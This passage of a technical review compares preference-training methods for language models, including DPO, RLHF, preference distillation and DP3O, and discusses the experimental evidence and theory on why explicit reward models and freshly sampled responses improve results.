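In the revised paper, each new objective beats its closest existing method by 1 to 3.4 points across both model sizes. In the first version, PMLE lost to DPO at the larger size. With 600 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so a difference under about 5 points could easily be chance. Only preference distillation's 5.7-point lead over REBEL exceeded that, and it fell to 2.8 points in the revision. Still, preference distillation beat REBEL at both sizes with nearly the same reward-model score and KL, which makes it the most promising of the three.

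PMLE's clearest benefit was staying much closer to the reference policy than DPO did. Training took about six hours on four GPUs, compared with three hours for DPO.

The largest gap is between methods with a reward model and methods without one. At 2.8 billion parameters, it is 22 to 27 points in the revised results, depending on the pair of methods compared. The two groups also differ in how they were trained. DPO and PMLE, which have no reward model, made a single pass over human comparisons, while the other four methods trained on about a million generated responses, which took two and a half days. In the first version, the larger DPO and RLHF models have the same average score of 1.83, even though GPT-4 preferred RLHF's summaries to the human ones far more often.

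The preference distillation experiment also differed somewhat from the theory. The loss can work on a fixed dataset, but Yun and colleagues followed REBEL's code and drew new pairs of responses from the current policy throughout training. The experiment therefore kept the sampling loop of reinforcement learning and changed only the update. Neither distillation theorem covers this version, because one assumes responses come from the dataset and the other assumes they come from the reference policy.

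They then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for general chat, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to see whether distribution learning would reduce the "alignment tax", the loss of existing abilities during preference training. They compared preference distillation only with REBEL:

| Test | Starting model | REBEL | Preference distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.8 | 65.6 | 65.7 |
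| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.3 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| ARC (science questions) | 62.0 | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.5 | 75.6 | 75.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 51.7 | 51.4 | 51.5 |
| HellaSwag (completing passages) | 78.7 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| Average of the six | 68.1 | 68.2 | 68.3 |
| Reward-model score | – | 2,610 | 2,697 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 8.10 | 7.89 | 7.79 |
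| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 30.50% | 31.68% | 33.04% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 30.50% | 31.25% | 32.59% |

Both methods left the average on the six ability tests slightly above where it started, so there was almost no alignment tax to reduce. Preference distillation got a higher score from the reward model and won more often on AlpacaEval, but both methods lowered the MT-Bench score, and distillation lowered it slightly more. The reward-model score is weak evidence because the same model supplied the training signal.

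The settings used in the experiments put the target far from people's proportions. For summaries, the researchers used a $\gamma$ of 0.01 for PMLE and 0.1 for preference distillation, and an entropy weight of 0.01 for reverse KL. If $\gamma$ described how people choose, one value should fit all three methods, since the human comparisons were the same. With reverse KL's entropy weight of 0.01 and KL weight of 0.05, the optimal policy in the three-answer example would give A more than 99.9% of the time. These settings strongly favour high scores over variety, though the trained model did not necessarily repeat itself, because a real prompt has many good summaries to share the probability.

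The summaries that GPT-4 judged didn't come directly from the learned distributions, either. The researchers used a sampling temperature of 0.1 for DPO and PMLE and 0.7 for the other methods, and a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. If a policy gives two next tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, sampling at 0.7 picks the more likely one 64% of the time, and sampling at 0.1 picks it 98% of the time. The DPO and PMLE summaries were therefore close to each policy's single most likely text.

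Yun and colleagues' results suggest that preference distillation produces summaries at least as good as REBEL's. They didn't report entropy, distinct-n, self-BLEU or any other measure of variety, so whether it also keeps answers more varied than RLHF does is still untested.

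## Explicit reward models and fresh samples: which of them explains the gains

In Yun and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the methods with an explicit reward model did much better than those without one, but they also trained on newly generated responses. Either difference could explain the gap. A separate reward model may learn people's preferences more easily than a policy does, or a policy may learn more from responses it has just generated than from old ones.

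### Why a reward model shouldn't help

It's odd that a reward model helps, since it learns from the same comparisons that DPO uses directly. According to the data processing inequality, a result from information theory, processing data can't add information about their source. Sampling more responses from the policy can't add any either, unless the labels come from someone with information the reward model lacks.

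Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under ideal conditions the two routes end at the same policy. They assume that both stages of RLHF find the exact optimum, and that the possible reward models are exactly the log-probabilities of the policies that training can choose. In the simplest version, an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty:

1. The reward model learns the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Every candidate set of scores is the log-probabilities of some policy, so the best scores are $\log\hat\pi$ for some policy $\hat\pi$.
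2. Reinforcement learning maximises the average score plus entropy. The solution is proportional to $e^{\log\hat\pi}$, which is $\hat\pi$ again.
3. Training a policy directly on the comparisons searches the same candidates with the same loss, so it also finds $\hat\pi$.

If the scores $\ln 0.5$, $\ln 0.3$ and $\ln 0.2$ best fit the comparisons between A, B and C, both routes give the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). A second theorem shows that RLHF and DPO agree when there is a reference policy, provided training can reach the best policies. Neither theorem depends on how many comparisons there are or how well they cover the possible responses.

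So if RLHF beats DPO on the same data, one of the assumptions must fail. The information argument only limits what an ideal learner could extract from the data. For example, fitting a straight line to ten noisy measurements adds no information to them, but the line usually predicts the next measurement better than copying the nearest one does.

### DP3O: one dataset, with and without a reward model

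Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, compared the two routes on a single dataset. They used a gold reward model, built from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, to relabel pairs of responses from Anthropic's dialogue data and later to evaluate the trained policies, though according to an appendix they used it only for evaluation. The policy and the explicit reward model started from the same fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

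Their method, DP3O, mixes the DPO loss with a distillation loss:

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E\big[-\hat p\ln p_\theta-(1-\hat p)\ln(1-p_\theta)\big]$$

Here $\hat p$ is the reward model's probability that people prefer the recorded winner, and $p_\theta=\sigma(\beta h)$ is the policy's. The mixture has the same effect as a single soft label of $\alpha+(1-\alpha)\hat p$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\hat p$ is 60%, the label is 80%. If $\hat p$ is 30%, meaning the reward model scores the recorded loser higher, the label is 65%. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives DPO, and $\alpha=0$ gives the KL version of NVIDIA's reward-aware preference optimisation.

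The main competing method was iterative DPO, which uses both the reward model and fresh samples. Each of its three rounds uses a third of the prompts. The current policy generates eight responses to each prompt, and DPO trains on the pair that the reward model ranks best and worst. The table shows how often each policy's responses got a higher gold reward.

| Method | Against the starting model | Against the data's preferred responses | Average | Training time |
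|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| Reward distillation (squared loss) | 79.5% | 49.7% | 64.6% | 1.54 hours |
| DP3O | 82.7% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 84.3% | 61.1% | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

DP3O closed half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO, in 42% less time, so Zhang and colleagues somewhat overstate its performance when they call it comparable to iterative DPO. Two variants of DPO that soften every label by the same amount averaged only 54.7% and 58.3%, so the gain must come from what the reward model learned about each pair.

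An appendix comes closest to separating the two explanations. It repeats the iterative procedure but has the policy's own implicit reward choose the best and worst responses, so there are fresh samples without an explicit reward model. It also tests an iterative version of DP3O. Arranged by where the scores and the responses came from, the average win rates are:

| Source of the scores | Recorded responses | Fresh responses |
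|---|---|---|
| No explicit reward model | 63.3% | 66.8% |
| Explicit reward model, hard labels | not reported | 72.7% |
| Explicit reward model, soft labels | 68.0% | 74.3% |

An explicit reward model with soft labels added 4.7 points on recorded responses and 7.5 on fresh ones. Fresh responses added 3.5 points without a reward model and 6.3 with one. Both therefore contributed to the gains in this experiment, and together they added more than the sum of their separate effects. In another test on recorded responses, DP3O did worse when its teacher was a policy trained by DPO instead of an explicit reward model.

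The comparison is less controlled than it looks. The paper's main text describes one learning rate and batch size for all the experiments, but its appendix lists a learning rate for the explicit reward model that is ten times the policy's. The training set had only about 4,700 prompts, enough for about 73 policy updates, so part of DPO's disadvantage could come from too little training.

The gains on general chat were small. Models trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, had the following win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after correction for length:

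| Starting model | DPO | Reward distillation | DP3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 15.1% | 16.6% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 18.2% | 17.3% | 19.3% |

With Mistral, DP3O led reward distillation by only 1 point. The paper claims a 2.5-point lead over the strongest baseline, but that is the lead over DPO. DP3O also lowered both models' scores on school mathematics, from 28.1 to 23.5 for Mistral and from 46.3 to 43.3 for Llama, although the average over six ability tests rose.

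### Filtering noise out of the labels

Hard labels are noisy even without labeling mistakes. In this simulation, about 30% of them went against the gold model's ranking, because the Bradley-Terry model makes each choice random. A learner that fits every label closely therefore learns a lot of noise.

To test whether an explicit reward model or DPO is more prone to overfitting, Zhang and colleagues replaced the training labels with random ones. Both scorers used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and, this time, the same learning rate. After three passes through the data, the explicit reward model was still close to random guessing, as it should be with nothing to learn. DPO memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and its loss on real held-out comparisons rose.

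They attribute this to the output layers. The reward model's output layer has about 2,000 parameters and returns one number per response, while the policy's has about 103 million and can adjust the log-ratio of each token separately. But the reward model also trains the billion or so parameters beneath its output layer, which are probably enough to memorise the labels too. The test shows that DPO memorised much more readily under these settings, but not that an explicit reward model can't memorise.

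A soft label from a reward model that hasn't memorised the noise removes the randomness of a single vote, as in preference distillation, but it introduces a bias if the reward model is wrong. For example, if people prefer a response 70% of the time and the policy implies 90%, the correct soft label of 70% gives a loss of 0.76, while a soft label of 80% gives 0.54.

The paper's main theorem describes this trade-off. It bounds the policy's true loss by

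$$\text{training loss}+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{V\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{n}\right)+O\big((1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E\|\hat p-p^*\|\big)$$

where $V$ is the variance of the training loss, $|\Pi|$ the number of possible policies, $n$ the number of comparisons and $p^*$ the true preference probabilities. A lower $\alpha$ puts more weight on the soft labels, which can reduce $V$ but increases the last term if the reward model is wrong. However, the proof treats the reward model as fixed in advance. In practice it learns from the same noisy labels as the policy, which is exactly what made its success puzzling, so the bound can't explain why its errors should be small.

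Another test raises doubts about how closely these win rates follow the teacher's quality. When a language model supplied the true preferences, a small model prompted to act as the teacher agreed with them only 52.2% of the time, little better than chance. The policy it taught still beat the reference policy 70.4% of the time. An explicit reward model agreed with the true preferences 82.4% of the time, and the policy it taught beat the reference policy 77.1% of the time.

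### Scores that depend on wording

A policy's implicit reward may also generalise less well than an explicit reward model for reasons unrelated to noise. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites several groups that observed this weaker generalisation, including Lin and colleagues (2024), and attributes it to how the two kinds of model compute a reward.

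An explicit reward model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called the hidden representation, and scores the response with a weighted sum of those numbers. Two responses that mean the same thing often have similar representations, so training that raises one score tends to raise the other. An implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios for the specific tokens in the response. If training makes "big" more likely at some position, the other tokens there must lose probability overall, and "large" may be among those that do. The analysis shows that raising one response's implicit reward can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it.

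To test this, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of scorer from six language models with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The explicit reward models were more often the more accurate on responses like those in training, and on paraphrased or translated versions of them. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects, the implicit rewards did as well or better. But a policy's fresh samples usually answer familiar kinds of prompt in new words, and the paraphrase tests suggest that an explicit reward model scores such responses more accurately.

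### Checking an answer and producing one

Swamy and colleagues favour another explanation, based on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. One example is the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but no known method quickly finds a valid route in every network that has one.

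They argue that on such problems, training a reward model on comparisons gives it a fairly simple rule for judging answers. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple rule, a much smaller set than all possible policies. DPO searches all possible policies, so it needs more data to find a good one.

In experiments on Reddit summaries, they used DPO's loss for both online and offline training, so the difference couldn't come from the optimiser. They report evidence against three other explanations: that online methods stay closer to the reference policy, that fresh samples make the optimisation easier, and that reward models can learn from a wider range of data. They don't rule out that these factors contribute.

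Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can separate good answers from bad ones without its policy learning to produce good ones. This refutes a stronger version of the argument, which holds that an implicit reward is a poor judge because its policy must learn to produce good answers too. An implicit reward can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one while the total probability of correct answers rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, a margin of 1 at $\beta=0.1$ raises that to at most about 22,000 in a trillion, so the policy still almost never writes a correct answer.

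They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model to tell Hamiltonian cycles from other routes. On new networks, the policy's implicit reward picked the correct route 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than an explicit reward model (98.0%). Yet the policy didn't write a single correct cycle, even for the networks in its training data.

This refutes the stronger version but not Swamy's argument, which is about how much data it takes to find a good policy. A policy that can't write a route isn't good, even if it judges routes almost perfectly.

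*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason the policy's task is harder. A reward model scores finished responses, while a policy chooses one token at a time. The policy's probability for the first token has to reflect how good the responses beginning with that token tend to be, which depends on how the reference policy would continue them. As a result, even a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

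The proof covers responses of two tokens, where the reward depends mainly on $k$ of $d$ possible features. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to $k\ln d/n$, while the squared error of any policy trained on the comparisons shrinks no faster than $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, $k\ln d$ is about 69 and $d$ is 1,000.

The result is weaker than these figures suggest. The faster rate requires an estimator that searches for the best set of $k$ features, which is generally impractical to compute. The practical alternative has a guarantee of $\sqrt{k\ln d/n}$, but the limit on DPO applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and at that size the practical guarantee is no better than DPO's limit. Ordinary reward models don't use either estimator. Still, the predicted pattern appeared in a small test with GPT-2, where explicit reward models had the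 advantage over DPO as the number of comparisons fell from 9,000 to 1,000.

### Cases where either method wins

None of this means that RLHF must beat DPO. Shi and colleagues also compare the methods with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, judging each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty. The outcome depends on what each network can represent:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
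|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy can't | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

In the last case, if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same scores, the two methods perform equally well, and DPO with fresh samples can beat both.

A small example shows why RLHF has an advantage when the policy is limited. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 0 and 4, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and $\beta=1$. The network is too simple to set the three probabilities freely and can only choose a single ratio, which applies both to B's probability over A's and to C's over B's.

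| Policy | A | B | C | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True optimum | 2% | 2% | 96% | 2.94 |
| RLHF | 0% | 2% | 98% | 2.92 |
| DPO | 5% | 20% | 75% | 2.59 |

DPO is trained to predict every kind of comparison in the data. People have no preference between A and B, so fitting that comparison moves the factor towards 1, and C loses much of its probability. RLHF measures the fit on the policy's own responses, where A and B are both rare, so an error in the ratio between them barely affects the fit.

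Fresh samples would help DPO here. If DPO trained on pairs drawn from its current policy, with exact preference probabilities as labels, nearly all the informative pairs would include C, and DPO would also learn to give C 98% of the time. But fresh samples don't always help a limited policy. Shi and colleagues construct a case where DPO gains nothing from them, even with a sampling method designed to make its updates resemble RLHF's.

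They tested the table's predictions with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, weakening the policy, the reward model, or both by freezing some of their layers. RLHF did better than DPO with the weak policy and worse with the weak reward model. RLHF also did worse when both were weak, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two.

Shi and colleagues say that earlier head-to-head results fit this pattern. They cite a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues on the Tulu 2 models, in which RLHF could beat DPO when it had a good reward model. They also suggest that DPO did better than PPO in the original DPO paper because PPO's reward model was weak. Predicting new results is harder than explaining these past ones, because nobody can directly check whether a large network can represent people's true preferences.

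### What fresh samples add

In 2024, Tang and colleagues tested whether the data, the optimisation, the loss function or the size of the model could explain why online training beats offline training. Zhang and colleagues object that this work overlooked the quality of the reward model. Others, including Song and colleagues in the same year, analysed the difference in terms of coverage and found that online DPO can succeed with a starting policy that covers the target less well than offline training needs.

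Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, add that coverage improves during training. They study simple policies whose log-ratios are weighted sums of fixed features, and aim for the RLHF optimum under the true reward. Their argument has four steps:

1. A coverage coefficient $C$ measures how much less the sampling policy's responses vary in the relevant features than the target's do. It is large when the sampling policy rarely writes what the target would.
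2. With $n$ comparisons of responses from the starting policy, no offline method can guarantee a squared error much below $C/n$.
3. An online method has the same problem in its first round. But if the batch is large enough, the first update moves the policy closer to the target, where $C$ is smaller.
4. The next batch comes from this better policy, so the same number of comparisons reduces the error further.

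If $\Delta_k$ is the distance from the target before an update, then, leaving out constants,

$$\Delta_{k+1}^2\approx\frac{C(\Delta_k)}{n}$$

In the worst case, $C$ grows like $e^{2\Delta}$. Suppose training starts at a distance of 3 and each round uses 400 comparisons:

| Round | Coverage coefficient | Distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.05 |

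An offline method that drew all 1,600 comparisons from the starting policy would reach only 0.50. But with 40 comparisons per round, the formula gives a distance of 3.2 after the first update, so the improvement never starts.

This doesn't solve the original puzzle, because the theory assumes that every new pair is labeled according to people's true preferences. Under that assumption, fresh samples bring in new information. The argument applies best to a developer who keeps collecting human comparisons, as Bai and colleagues did each week. If a learned reward model supplies the labels, the policy converges to that model's preferences rather than people's.

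Kim and colleagues also tested fresh samples on general chat, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The same reward model scored every method's responses, so it can't explain the differences between the methods' results. The starting model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 32.0%.

| Method | Fixed pairs | Fresh pairs each round |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 45.4% |
| Preference distillation | 36.5% | 44.0% |
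| REBEL | 33.9% | 42.9% |

Fresh pairs added 4 to 9 points. They also helped in a smaller experiment on Reddit summaries, where DPO on fixed pairs stopped improving after one pass through the data and then got worse.

Preference distillation did worse than DPO in both columns, whereas soft labels had helped in the DP3O experiments. The hard labels may explain the difference. If they always follow the reward model's ranking, they contain no random noise for soft labels to remove. DP3O made its gains when about 30% of the labels contradicted the gold ranking, and human comparisons are probably closer to that. The preference distillation result also depends on the experimenters' choice to multiply the reward model's score gaps by 100 when converting them into probabilities.

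For distillation, a separate theorem shows how much fresh samples can help when a learned reward model scores them. The policy's error has three parts. The first shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, the second shrinks by a constant factor each round, and the third is the reward model's error, which stays the same no matter how many samples the policy generates.

Zhang and colleagues found that this last error can do serious damage. They flipped some of the training labels at random, on top of the disagreement already present, and measured the average win rates again:

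| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Reward distillation | 64.6% | 55.3% | 37.8% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With 45% of the labels flipped, almost no signal remains. DP3O beat its starting model 54.2% of the time, so it had learned very little but did not get worse. Iterative DPO beat its starting model 24.4% of the time after one round and 16.8% after three. In each round, a reward model that had learned almost nothing picked the best and worst of eight responses, and iterative DPO trained on that choice as if it were certain. A soft label close to 50% would have barely changed the policy.
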